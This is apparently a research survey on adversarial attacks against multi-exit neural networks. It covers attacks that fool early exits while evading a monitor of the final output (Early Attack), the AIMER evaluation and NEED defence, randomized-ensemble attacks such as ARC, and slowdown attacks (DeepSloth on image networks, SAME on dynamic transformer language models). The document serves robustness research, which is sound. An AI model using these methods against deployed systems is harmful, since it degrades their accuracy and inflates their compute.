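Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, froze the weights of a normally trained 152-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and trained a linear classifier on each layer. Attacks with a bound of 8/255 reduced accuracy to zero at the targeted layer but otherwise mainly affected nearby layers. Early, middle and late layers formed three rough groups, and attacks on one group did not generally fool the others. When an attack made the final classifier assign an image to a different class, the probability of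 that class rose only in the very last layers.

Haque and Yang attacked the final output of multi-exit versions of VGG-16, ResNet-56 and MobileNet. For every combination of network and dataset, more than 77% of the examples that changed the final label also changed the label at the first exit.

The size of the changes may explain much of this gap. Haque and Yang report an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 23.2 decibels for their adversarial images, which corresponds to a typical change of about 18/255 per pixel value. An image whose pixel values change by at most 8/255 can't have a ratio below 30 decibels. Larger changes should fool more exits, whether or not the attacker targets them. Haque and Yang also don't mention excluding images on which the first exit disagreed with the final output before the attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's network is much deeper, and its layers were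 not trained together with the classifiers attached to them. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

### Low transfer is not a defence by itself

If an attack on one layer doesn't fool the others, combining their predictions should give the right answer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a defence on this idea, which feeds the network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and combines the layers' logits with a rule called CrossMax. The rule first subtracts each layer's highest logit from all its logits, then subtracts from each class's scores the highest that any layer gives it. The final score for a class is its third-highest score across the layers, so one or two badly fooled layers can't determine the result. Without adversarial training, their best ensembles kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack.

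A stronger attack removed most of this robustness. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained a version with the published code and tested it on 100 images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack and 54.0% under 500 steps of PGD. It fell to 32.6% when they made the examples on a copy of the network that replaced CrossMax with the plain mean of the layers' logits, then gave them to the real network. Averaging gradients over the random noise lowered accuracy to 27.5%, and further steps, more averaging and a margin loss lowered it to 11.3%. On CIFAR-100, the same sequence of attacks lowered accuracy from 47.9% to 13.8%.

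Once Zhang and colleagues got around CrossMax's gradient masking, they could attack all the layers together, much as an average attack does. Low transfer limits an attacker who targets only one layer, but it offers little protection against one who includes every layer in the objective.

### Fooling the early exits but not the last

An attacker can also deliberately prevent transfer to the last exit. Haque and Yang's Early Attack changes the prediction at every early exit but not at the last. A monitor that checks only the last exit's output would not detect the attack, but a network that stops early would return wrong predictions.

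Let $c$ be the last exit's original label and $p_{i,c}$ the probability that exit $i$ gives it. The attack looks for a change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|\delta\| + 50\Big( -\lambda \sum_{k \ne c} \max(p_{N,c} - p_{N,k},\, 0) + \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} p_{i,c} \Big)$$

The first sum rewards a wide lead for the original label at the last exit. The second penalises any probability that the early exits give to that label. The constant $\lambda$ balances the two sums, and Haque and Yang tried six values from 0.001 to 40. Their printed formula includes the last exit in the second sum, but their explanation leaves it out. Like the Carlini-Wagner attack, this attack penalises the size of the change to the input and sets no fixed bound on it.

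The attack succeeds only if every early exit's label differs from the last exit's, which must not have changed. The success rates at the best $\lambda$ were:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 35% | 86% |
| MobileNet | 11% | 97% |
| ResNet-56 | 81% | 96% |

PGD and FGSM succeeded on at most 2% of images, because their objectives did nothing to protect the last exit.

Under the first-order account, such images can exist even when the exits' gradients are well aligned, because an attacker can remove from one exit's gradient the part that points along another's and move only along what remains. If the cosine between the two gradients is 0.98, as in the example of shared layers, the remaining part is about a fifth as long as the full gradient. The attacker then needs a change about five times as large for the same rise in loss, but can leave the other exit's loss roughly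 where it was.

The attack's failures fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, MobileNet's last two exits are only two layers apart, and the attack typically fooled every early exit except the second-to-last. On VGG-16, the attack either changed the final label as well or left several late exits correct. It usually worked on ResNet-56, whose exits are further apart. Haque and Yang conclude that adding exits makes a network more robust to this attack because neighbouring exits then depend on each other more. However, they compared three architectures and did not vary the number of exits within any one of them.

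Spacing also can't explain why the success rate on MobileNet rises from 11% to 97% between the two datasets. Haque and Yang suggest that the larger final layer needed for 100 classes weakens the relationship between the last exit and the earlier ones. The definition of success may also contribute. An early exit counts as fooled without any attack if its prediction already differs from the last exit's, and such differences are probably more common with 100 classes.

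Early Attack examples rarely kept both the final label and the early-exit errors on a separately trained network. When Haque and Yang transferred them from ResNet-56 to MobileNet on CIFAR-10, the final label stayed the same on 82% of images, but on those images an average of only 0.85 early exits were wrong. From MobileNet to ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, the average rose to 3.26 early exits, but the final label stayed the same on only 38% of images.

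## Choosing which exits to attack when the defender chooses which exit answers

An adversarial example often fails at exits the attacker did not target, so an attack can look weak just because the prediction comes from a different exit. Xu and colleagues argue that this has led earlier papers to overestimate the robustness of multi-exit networks. They study exit mismatch, in which the exits the attacker targets differ from those that give the prediction.

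In this setting, the defender chooses a set of exits and answers by averaging their logits. The attacker also chooses a set of exits and makes a partial attack, which raises the mean loss over that set. Both sides fix their choices before the evaluation and can't change them from image to image. A choice can be random, for example exit 3 half the time and exit 5 otherwise. If the defender's choice is random, the attacker knows the probabilities but not which exit the defender will draw.

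### The assumption that a matching attack is strongest

Let $\mathrm{Acc}(A, D)$ be the robust accuracy when the attacker targets set $A$ and the defender answers from set $D$. Xu and colleagues assume that

$$\mathrm{Acc}(D, D) \le \mathrm{Acc}(A, D) \quad\text{for every } A \ne D$$

If the attacker leaves out some of the exits that answer, those exits' logits still pull the average towards the right class. If the attacker includes extra exits, part of the change to the image goes into fooling exits that don't affect the answer. If none of the attacked exits answer, the attack works only if it transfers to the exits that do.

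The clearest evidence comes from an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 with four exits, which always answers from exit 3. The table gives its accuracy in percent:

| Exits attacked | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.43 | 80.15 |
| 2 | 65.76 | 74.28 |
| 3 | 45.86 | 42.41 |
| 4 | 56.54 | 59.34 |
| All (average attack) | 52.09 | 56.49 |

When exit 3 answers, a PGD-20 attack on any other single exit leaves accuracy 11 to 30 points higher than an attack on exit 3. The average attack lowers accuracy more than attacking any one of the other exits because it includes exit 3 among its targets, but it still leaves accuracy six points higher than attacking exit 3 alone.

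In their supplement, Xu and colleagues acknowledge counterexamples in "extremely special cases" and suggest that estimation error explains them. They estimated each accuracy from 640 images, which gives a standard error of about two percentage points, so chance could easily reverse the ranking of two attacks on similar sets of exits.

The assumption can also fail if the answering exits mask their gradients. An attack on a different target may then work better, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' test of the CrossMax defence.

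Even when the attacker and defender use the same exits, a partial attack doesn't quite target the defender's answer, because it raises the mean of the exits' losses while the defender averages their logits. Suppose there are two classes and two exits, and let the margin be the true class's logit minus the other logit. A change that leaves margins of $-6$ and $8$ gives a mean loss of 3.0, but the average margin is $1$, so the network answers correctly. A change that leaves a margin of $-1$ at both exits makes the network answer wrongly, with a mean loss of only 1.3. Maximizing the mean loss would therefore select the first change, which doesn't cause an error. A white-box attacker could avoid this by raising the loss of the averaged logits instead.

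### How AIMER chooses its targets

Xu and colleagues' evaluation method, AIMER (Adaptive Evaluation of Multi-Exit Robustness), leaves PGD as it is and chooses which exits it attacks. For a network with $L$ exits, it works as follows:

1. List all $2^L - 1$ non-empty sets of exits. Four exits give 15 sets. The attacker can target any of them, and the defender can answer from any of them.
2. Make a partial attack on each set, using five batches of 128 images, and measure the accuracy of every possible answering set on the altered images. The results form a payoff matrix $M$, where $M_{ij}$ is the accuracy when the attacker targets set $i$ and the defender answers from set $j$.
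3. Write the defender's behaviour as a probability $s_j$ for each set. A fixed choice has probability 1, and a random choice has known probabilities. For a confidence rule, run an average attack on a few batches and count how often each exit answers.
4. Compute the expected accuracy under each attack, $\sum_j M_{ij} s_j$.
5. Attack the set that gives the lowest expected accuracy. If several sets tie, pick among them at random.

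Step 2 takes the most computation. If the program reuses each altered image for all the answering sets, a four-exit network requires 9,600 runs of PGD, about as many as attacking each image in the CIFAR-10 test set once. A seven-exit network requires 81,280. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this exponential growth limits AIMER on networks with many exits.

### A payoff matrix for two exits

Suppose a network has two exits, and to keep the matrix small, each side may choose only one of them. The entries are accuracies in percent:

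| | Exit 1 answers | Exit 2 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on exit 1 | 40 | 70 |
| Attack on exit 2 | 70 | 50 |

In each column, accuracy is lowest when the attack targets the exit that answers, as Xu and colleagues assume. If the defender answers from exit 1 on 80% of images, attacking exit 1 leaves an expected accuracy of $0.8 \times 40 + 0.2 \times 70 = 46\%$, and attacking exit 2 leaves $0.8 \times 70 + 0.2 \times 50 = 66\%$. AIMER would therefore attack exit 1.

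The defender can anticipate this. Always using exit 1 gives 40% accuracy, because the attacker will target it, and always using exit 2 gives 50%. If the defender uses exit 1 with probability $p$, the two attacks leave accuracies of

$$40p + 70(1-p) = 70 - 30p \quad\text{and}\quad 70p + 50(1-p) = 50 + 20p$$

The attacker picks the attack that leaves the lower accuracy, so the defender does best when both attacks leave the same accuracy. This happens at $p = 0.4$, where accuracy is 58% under either attack. The attacker can hold the defender to 58% by attacking exit 1 with probability 0.4. Neither side can then do better by changing its own probabilities, so these strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

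Xu and colleagues' defence, NEED (Nash Equilibrium Enhanced Defense), does the same calculation for all $2^L - 1$ sets. It looks for the probabilities that give the highest guaranteed accuracy $u$, by solving the linear program

$$\max_{s,\,u} \; u \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j M_{ij}s_j \ge u \;\text{ for every } i, \quad s_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j s_j = 1$$

At prediction time, the network draws a set with these probabilities and averages its exits' logits. NEED does not retrain the network.

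### What AIMER adds to the standard attacks

The paper's abstract reports that AIMER measures robustness 13.52% lower than previous methods under AutoAttack. This figure comes from the ResNet-18 that always answers from exit 3, where accuracy is 55.92% under max-average and 42.40% under AIMER. A plain single attack on exit 3 leaves 42.41%, so on this network AIMER only identifies which exit gives the answer, and a white-box attacker already knows that.

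The comparison is also unfair to earlier work. Xu and colleagues' main results include only one single-exit attack, on the last exit, and they built this network to show what happens when a different exit answers. Hu and colleagues attacked every exit in turn and reported the lowest accuracy, so their procedure would have found the weakness too.

AIMER's advantage is larger when the answering exit varies. The next table compares accuracies, in percent, under AIMER and under the strongest of three standard attacks (single on the last exit, average and max-average), using PGD-100. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, and L2W-DEN and RANet are architectures designed with several exits.

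| Network and dataset | How the exit is chosen | Strongest standard attack | AIMER | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Always exit 3 | 49.72 (max-average) | 43.21 | 6.51 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | Exit 3 or 5 at random | 39.17 (max-average) | 37.70 | 1.47 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | Confidence | 35.98 (max-average) | 35.69 | 0.29 |
| MSDNet, CIFAR-10 | Confidence | 38.40 (average) | 33.73 | 4.67 |
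| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | Confidence | 49.53 (max-average) | 49.10 | 0.43 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | Confidence | 47.90 (single) | 46.68 | 1.22 |
| L2W-DEN, CIFAR-10 | Confidence | 44.67 (average) | 41.86 | 2.81 |
| RANet, CIFAR-10 | Confidence | 43.50 (average) | 42.38 | 1.12 |
| MSDNet, Tiny ImageNet | Confidence | 10.36 (average) | 10.10 | 0.26 |

AIMER is the strongest attack in every row, but its advantage is more than one point on only four of the seven networks with a confidence rule, and more than three points on only one. Much of its value is that evaluators don't have to guess which standard attack will work best. On the CIFAR-10 MSDNet, for example, an evaluator who ran only max-average would have measured 43.72%, ten points above AIMER's figure.

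Xu and colleagues also generated 200 random defender strategies and found that AIMER led to less mismatch and lower expected accuracy than attacks on the last exit, on all exits or on randomly chosen sets of exits. The accuracy result is true by construction, because they calculated expected accuracy from the same matrix that AIMER uses to pick the attack with the lowest expected accuracy.

### Confidence rules as random choices

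AIMER replaces a network's confidence rule with the overall frequency of each exit. The real rule depends on the image, and an attack can change which exit answers.

Suppose an attack on exit 1 makes that exit wrong on 60 of 100 images. On 40 of those, exit 1 loses so much confidence that the network moves on to exit 2, which is right. On the other 20, the network stops at exit 1 with a wrong answer. It answers the remaining 40 images correctly, so its real accuracy is 80%. If exit 2 is right on 90 of the 100 images and each exit answered half the time in AIMER's measurements, AIMER predicts $0.5 \times 40 + 0.5 \times 90 = 65\%$. It could therefore choose this attack over a stronger one that would reduce accuracy to 70%.

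Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the frequencies are only a surrogate and need better theoretical support. But they run the final evaluation through the real exit rule, so the measured accuracies are valid upper limits even if the attack was poorly chosen. An evaluator could simplify the procedure and avoid the surrogate by making all 15 partial attacks on the 640 images, passing the altered images through the real rule and keeping the attack that leaves the lowest accuracy. This needs no more attack runs than building the payoff matrix.

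### The comparison with expectation over transformation

Expectation over transformation (EoT), which averages gradients over random draws, is an obvious alternative when the answering exit is uncertain. Xu and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-18 with a confidence rule, using PGD-20:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| EoT, 1 draw per step | 50.93 | 3.85 |
| EoT, 5 draws | 47.37 | 19.3 |
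| EoT, 10 draws | 45.79 | 38.7 |
| EoT, 20 draws | 45.12 | 77.8 |
| AIMER | 45.22 | 3.88 |

EoT needs 20 draws to match AIMER, and then takes 20 times as long per image. That comparison excludes AIMER's preprocessing, which took another 102 seconds on a four-exit ResNet-18. With preprocessing included, 10,000 images would take about 141 seconds with AIMER and 778 with EoT, or five to six times as long. EoT would be faster for fewer than about 1,400 images.

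The 20 draws are probably unnecessary. If the attacker knows the probability of each set, the program can compute the expected loss exactly at every step as a weighted sum. This would take about as long as an average attack and need no payoff matrix.

### Why AutoAttack is sometimes weaker than PGD

On the ResNet-18 that answers from exit 3, AutoAttack is stronger than PGD-20 when it targets exit 3 and weaker in every other case. When both target exit 1, for example, AutoAttack leaves 80.15% accuracy and PGD-20 leaves 75.43%. The gap can be much larger on networks with a confidence rule. On L2W-DEN, AIMER leaves 62.15% accuracy with AutoAttack and 41.86% with PGD-100. On ViT-B/16, the figures are 54.98% and 49.10%, respectively.

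Xu and colleagues suspect that AutoAttack's gradient-free part transfers poorly, but that may not be the only cause. AutoAttack also stops at its first success, so the image may only just fool the targeted exits, especially if it comes from FAB. PGD keeps raising the loss until its last step, which gives the image a better chance of fooling other exits too.

Untargeted exits can't fully explain why AutoAttack is sometimes weaker than PGD. On L2W-DEN, an average attack targets every exit, yet accuracy is 65.04% under AutoAttack and 46.65% under PGD-20. AutoAttack's early stopping might explain this case too, since an image that only just fools the combined exits could still fail to fool the exit that answers. Whatever the cause, an evaluation of a multi-exit network should report both PGD and AutoAttack results and use the lower accuracy.

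### How much NEED improves accuracy

NEED has the highest robust accuracy under AIMER with PGD-20 on all five networks in the next table. The figures are in percent. "Fixed exit" means the multi-exit network always answers from its main exit.

| Network and dataset | Single-exit network | Fixed exit | Confidence rule | NEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 49.82 | 50.65 | 51.30 | 52.77 |
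| VGG-16, SVHN | 43.35 | 42.33 | 42.33 | 45.32 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 43.78 | 49.37 | 49.23 | 50.78 |
| L2W-DEN, CIFAR-10 | – | 32.84 | 44.12 | 48.03 |
| RANet, CIFAR-10 | – | 38.03 | 44.20 | 45.92 |

On WideResNet, NEED scores 7.00 points above the single-exit network. A multi-exit network with a fixed exit already gains 5.59 of those points, and choosing the exit at random adds only the other 1.41. Across the five networks, NEED beats the better of the two other ways of choosing an exit by 1.4 to 3.9 points.

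Some of that gain may come from averaging rather than randomness, because NEED can draw sets of several exits and average their logits, while the fixed-exit network uses one exit. Xu and colleagues don't compare NEED with the best fixed set of exits, whose accuracy can be read off the diagonal of the payoff matrix. NEED may also lose some of the computation that early exits save, because any set that includes the last exit requires running the whole network. Xu and colleagues don't compare the computation used by the different ways of choosing exits.

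The size of the improvement depends on the attack. They combined NEED with four methods of adversarial training on VGG-16 for CIFAR-10:

| Training | PGD-100, single exit | PGD-100, NEED | AutoAttack, single exit | AutoAttack, NEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.13 | 47.03 | 43.09 | 46.07 |
| TRADES | 45.48 | 45.87 | 42.06 | 47.77 |
| MART | 42.44 | 43.90 | 38.58 | 43.58 |
| FAT | 42.73 | 43.80 | 38.03 | 43.61 |

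NEED gains 0.4 to 1.5 points under PGD-100 and 3.0 to 5.7 points under AutoAttack. On the single-exit networks, AutoAttack is three to five points stronger than PGD-100. On the networks with NEED, it is less than one point stronger, and with TRADES it is weaker than PGD-100. The larger gains under AutoAttack may therefore be mostly because AutoAttack is less effective against randomly chosen exits.

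NEED gives little protection to a network without adversarial training. On the same VGG-16, PGD-20 reduces accuracy to 0.11% with a single exit and to 1.70% with NEED.

### Whether NEED faced a strong enough attack

In the Nash equilibrium, the attacker uses the same probabilities for every image, but a real white-box attacker can keep the best partial attack on each one. The payoff matrix records only averages over images, so it isn't enough to predict how well NEED would do against that attacker.

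Both groups of 100 images below produce the two-exit payoff matrix from earlier:

| What the two attacks can do | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Either attack fools both exits | 30 | 30 |
| Each attack fools only its own target | 20 | 0 |
| Only exit 1 can be fooled, by the attack on exit 1 | 10 | 30 |
| Only exit 2 can be fooled, by the attack on exit 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Neither exit can be fooled | 40 | 20 |

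The defender's equilibrium strategy answers from exit 1 with probability 0.4 and is expected to give 58% accuracy. If the attacker chooses the better attack for each image, accuracy falls to 54% on group A and 46% on group B. On group B, the defender would do better by always answering from exit 2, which gives 50%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when a random choice helps against an attacker of this kind. Their measure of error, for classifiers chosen with probabilities $s_i$, is

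$$\eta(s) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta} \sum_i s_i \,\mathbf{1}\{\text{classifier } i \text{ is wrong on } x + \delta\}\Big]$$

The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker can choose a different change for every image. For two classifiers, let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be their separate error rates under attack, and let $r$ be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either classifier but no single change fools both. If $r$ is greater than $|\eta_1 - \eta_2|$, the best choice is to use each classifier half the time, and the error rate is

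$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - r)$$

Otherwise, the defender can do no better than always using the more robust classifier.

In both groups of images, $\eta_1$ is 0.6 and $\eta_2$ is 0.5. In group A, $r$ is 0.2, so equal probabilities are best and give 55% accuracy. In group B, $r$ is zero and randomizing does not help. The probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 from the payoff matrix are not optimal for either group. With three or more classifiers, unequal probabilities can be optimal.

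For exits, $r$ is hard to guess, because a single change might fool two exits even when attacks rarely transfer between them.

### What happened to an earlier random defence

An earlier defence based on random choice failed, and its evaluation had used too weak an attack. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proposed choosing at random between an adversarially trained network and a second network trained on adversarial examples that fool the first. They tested this with PGD on the expected loss, which they computed exactly from the two networks' probabilities.

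Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) proved in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that PGD on the expected loss can miss an adversarial example even when the classifiers are linear. In their example, two classifiers have exactly opposite weights. At the original image, the two gradients cancel and PGD never moves, although a large enough step in either direction would fool one of the classifiers. A random start would get PGD moving here, but it doesn't help when the combined gradient leads to an image that fools neither classifier.

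The ARC attack takes the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one most likely to be chosen. For each classifier, it finds the nearest boundary with another class, treating the classifier as linear around the current image. It then moves the image toward that boundary, far enough to cross it even after the total change is rescaled to the allowed size. ARC keeps the change only if the expected accuracy does not rise.

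On CIFAR-10, PGD on the expected loss left a random pair of ResNet-20 networks with 61.10% accuracy, compared with 45.66% for the adversarially trained network alone. ARC lowered the pair's accuracy to 40.71% and the single network's to 42.36%, so the pair was slightly less accurate under ARC than one of its members. Random restarts did not help PGD find this weakness, since the pair's accuracy was 62.80% with one random start and 62.95% with ten.

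Low transfer of adversarial examples between networks made PGD's overestimate of robustness larger. Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested a random choice among three of Yang and colleagues' networks, which are trained to resist each other's adversarial examples. Accuracy was 43.36% under PGD on the expected loss and 14.88% under ARC.

NEED is probably less fragile than the broken defence, because every exit in its main experiments has adversarial training, whereas one of the networks in the broken defence had no resistance to direct attacks. When Dbouk and Shanbhag chose at random among separately trained networks that all had adversarial training, the gap between PGD and ARC was fairly small. Choosing at random did improve robust accuracy, but by less than three points with eight networks and an l2 bound. In the 2023 paper, they tested four such ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with the usual l-infinity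 bound. Accuracy under ARC was 51.43%, compared with 48.72% for one network, and their training method raised it to 52.13%.

Those gains are similar in size to NEED's, so NEED's results are plausible. But exits share layers, unlike separate networks, so they may be easier to fool together, and choosing among them at random would then help less. Xu and colleagues did not test NEED against ARC or an attack that chooses the best exit set for each image. With four exits, trying all 15 partial attacks on each image would take about 58 milliseconds with PGD-20, less than EoT with 20 draws. If that lowered accuracy by even two or three points, most of NEED's measured advantage could disappear, although a fair comparison would give the other networks the same number of attack runs.

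### Work on the wider problem

NEED finds an equilibrium of a restricted game in which the attacker has only $2^L - 1$ moves. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) studies the more general game, proves that approximate equilibria always exist, and gives algorithms for training a mixture of classifiers that comes close to an equilibrium. Xu and colleagues point out that this method changes the training, whereas NEED changes only how a trained network answers.

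Perdomo and Singer showed that finding the best attack on a random choice of classifiers is NP-hard in general, even for linear classifiers, if the number of classifiers grows with the size of the input. In 2025, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues showed that existing attacks on random mixtures, including ARC, each lack at least one of two properties that such an attack should have, and proposed a new one, the Lattice Climber Attack. No published study appears to have tried this attack on NEED, or to have retested AIMER independently.

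Formal verification could settle some of these questions without choosing an attack. *Bridging Efficiency and Safety* (Elboher, Raviv and colleagues, 2025) defines a robustness property for networks with early exits and shows how existing solvers can check it. Such a proof covers every allowed change to an image, so it can't overestimate robustness the way an attack on the wrong exits can.

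## Attacks that change when a network exits

An attacker may want to make a multi-exit network use more computation, whatever label it outputs. The network saves computation only when an early exit is confident enough in its prediction. If none is, the image must pass through every layer. In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) used PGD to make such images. They call the attack DeepSloth and compare it to the denial-of-service attacks that overload websites.

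### Pushing every exit towards uncertainty

Let $u$ be the uniform distribution, which gives each of $m$ classes a probability of $1/m$, and let $p_i(x')$ be the probabilities at exit $i$. The cross-entropy between them is

$$H(u, p_i) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{c=1}^{m} \log p_{i,c}$$

It reaches its minimum, $\log m$, when the exit gives every class the same probability. That output has the highest possible entropy and the lowest possible confidence, so it keeps the image from leaving under either common exit rule. DeepSloth lowers the sum of these terms over every exit except the last, where the network has to stop anyway:

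$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_B\Big(x^t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_x \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} H(u, p_i(x^t))\Big)\Big)$$

This is targeted PGD with the uniform distribution as the target at each exit. Hong and colleagues print a plus sign before $\alpha$, presumably by mistake, since it would make the exits more confident. They use a bound of 0.03 and 30 steps of 0.002, just enough to cross the ball from one side to the other.

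The derivative of $H(u, p_i)$ with respect to the logit of class $c$ is $p_{i,c} - 1/m$. With four classes, it is 0.69 for a class with a probability of 0.94 and almost zero when every class is near 0.25. An exit whose probabilities are nearly uniform therefore contributes almost nothing to the gradient, and the remaining steps mainly affect the exits that are still confident. In the average attack on labels, an exit that is already wrong keeps contributing to the gradient.

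### One output before and after the attack

Suppose an exit distinguishes four animals and the picture shows a horse. Under a confidence rule, the exit answers if its highest probability is at least 0.9. Under an entropy rule, it answers if the entropy is below 0.5. The probabilities here are invented:

| Image | Horse | Dog | Cat | Deer | Highest probability | Entropy | Decision under either rule |
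|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.29 | Answer "horse" |
| After a slowdown attack | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 1.38 | Continue |
| After an attack on the label | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.25 | Answer "dog" |

After the slowdown attack, the exit still ranks "horse" first, but its entropy is close to the maximum of 1.39, so the network continues to its later layers. The attack on the label makes the exit predict the wrong class with slightly more confidence than before, so the network stops as early as it would have without an attack.

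### Results on image networks

Hong and colleagues tested four networks. They used the method of Kaya and colleagues to add exits to VGG-16, MobileNet and ResNet-56, which then had 14, 14 and 27 exits and used a confidence rule to decide when to exit. The fourth network was an MSDNet with six exits and an entropy rule. They set the thresholds so that each network lost at most 5% of its best accuracy by exiting early.

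They measure speed by efficacy, which is the area under a curve. The curve shows the share of test images that have left the network by each fraction of the full computation. Efficacy is roughly the average share of computation that the exits save. If half the images leave after a quarter of the computation and the rest use all of it, efficacy is about 0.38.

The table gives efficacy and accuracy before and after DeepSloth:

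| Network | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | Tiny ImageNet, before | Tiny ImageNet, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet | 0.89 / 85% | 0.06 / 17% | 0.64 / 55% | 0.06 / 7% |
| VGG-16 | 0.77 / 88% | 0.01 / 13% | 0.39 / 57% | 0.00 / 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.83 / 87% | 0.01 / 12% | 0.42 / 57% | 0.02 / 6% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.52 / 87% | 0.00 / 19% | 0.25 / 51% | 0.00 / 7% |

The attack removes nearly all of the computational savings from exiting early. It also lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 to not far above the 10% of random guessing, although its objective doesn't use the true label. This happens because tiny differences decide which class scores highest when an output is almost uniform.

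By choosing a target slightly off uniform, the attacker can delay exits with or without greatly reducing accuracy. On VGG-16, a target that favoured the true class left 81% accuracy and an efficacy of 0.02, while one that favoured a wrong class left 4% accuracy and an efficacy of 0.01. An operator who checked only the network's answers would have trouble noticing the attack that favoured the true class.

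Attacks on labels tend to speed the network up instead. Under the average attack, VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10% while its efficacy rose from 0.77 to 0.85. Haque and Yang found some exceptions when they made adversarial examples on single-output networks and ran them through the multi-exit versions. More than 45% of their FGSM examples for CIFAR-100 left the network more than one exit later than the original image did. PGD examples caused less delay on average, probably because they make the exits more confident in the wrong class.

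### Whether a slowdown is worth the attacker's effort

DeepSloth needs 30 forward and backward passes to make the victim run, at most, one full forward pass, so the attacker uses more computation than the victim. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for settings in which a late exit causes harm beyond the extra computation.

A network can be split between a small device and a server. The device runs the layers up to the first exit and sends the image to the server only if that exit's confidence is too low. Sending the image adds about 11 milliseconds. An MSDNet split this way normally sends 5% of CIFAR-10 images and 67% of Tiny ImageNet images, for average delays of 0.5 and 7.4 milliseconds. DeepSloth raised those shares to 96% and 99.97%, and both average delays to about 11 milliseconds.

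The paper's abstract describes this as a 1.5 to 5 times increase in latency. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that those figures compare the added delay with the 2 milliseconds the attacker spends on each image. Compared with normal latency, the increase is about twentyfold on CIFAR-10 and 1.5-fold on Tiny ImageNet.

The attacker can also compute one change and add it to every image. This universal version is much weaker. It reduced VGG-16's efficacy on CIFAR-10 from 0.77 to 0.62, and MSDNet's only from 0.89 to 0.85.

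Slowdowns transfer between separate networks, but not reliably. Images made on the MSDNet reduced VGG-16's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.63, while images made on VGG-16 reduced MSDNet's only from 0.89 to 0.87. When the attacker trained a substitute VGG-16 on half of the victim's training data, the victim's efficacy fell to 0.45, or to 0.66 with a tenth of the data. The MSDNet images also reduced the computation saved by SkipNet, which skips layers and has no exits, from about 50% to 32%.

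### Why adversarial training against one attack may not stop the other

Hong and colleagues adversarially trained a VGG-16 with PGD, then added exits and trained them on different kinds of altered images. The table gives efficacy and accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first row shows a network with no adversarial training.

| Images used to train the exits | No attack | Average attack | DeepSloth |
|---|---|---|---|
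| Unaltered | 0.77 / 89% | 0.85 / 10% | 0.01 / 13% |
| Average attack | 0.53 / 72% | 0.47 / 35% | 0.32 / 70% |
| DeepSloth | 0.74 / 72% | 0.82 / 14% | 0.44 / 67% |
| DeepSloth and PGD | 0.61 / 73% | 0.63 / 23% | 0.33 / 70% |

Exits trained on the average attack keep almost all their accuracy under DeepSloth but lose two fifths of their efficacy. They also save less computation without an attack. Exits trained on DeepSloth images are faster, but the average attack reduces their accuracy to 14%. Training on both kinds of image lowers efficacy again and recovers only part of the accuracy.

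Label robustness requires only that the true class stay ahead of the others, but speed also requires a wide margin. Suppose an exit gives the true class, "horse", a probability of 0.6 on every image in the ball. No allowed change can make its prediction wrong, but with a threshold of 0.9 the network never stops there.

If an exit's confidence threshold is above 0.5, an attacker who can change its label can also stop it from answering. Suppose some allowed image changes the exit's answer from "horse" to "dog". Every image on the straight line from the original to that image is also allowed. The probabilities change continuously along the line, so at some point the top two classes must tie. Neither can then exceed 0.5, so the exit does not answer. An exit that stayed confident throughout the ball would therefore be safe from both attacks.

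This makes the efficacy of 0.44 in the third row look doubtful. The average attack fools that network on most images, so many of its exits must have low-confidence images that an attack could reach. This argument treats each exit separately, and one image may not produce low confidence at every exit, but a stronger slowdown attack might well lower the efficacy.

### Slowing down language models

PGD can change a pixel value by a tiny amount, but a sentence has no word slightly different from "but". Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency*, replaced the gradient step with a search. Their attack, SAME, may change up to 10% of the words in a text and repeats three steps:

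1. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the model, and use it to find the most influential words.
2. Generate 100 altered texts. One version of SAME swaps, inserts, deletes or replaces single characters. The other substitutes whole words, using the gradient to estimate the effect of each.
3. Run the model on the altered texts and keep the five that exit latest.

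SAME uses the gradient only to find candidate changes. It then chooses among them based on where the network actually exits, which PGD never checks. In one film review, it changed "but" to "bujt", which obscures the contrast for the model but not for a human reader.

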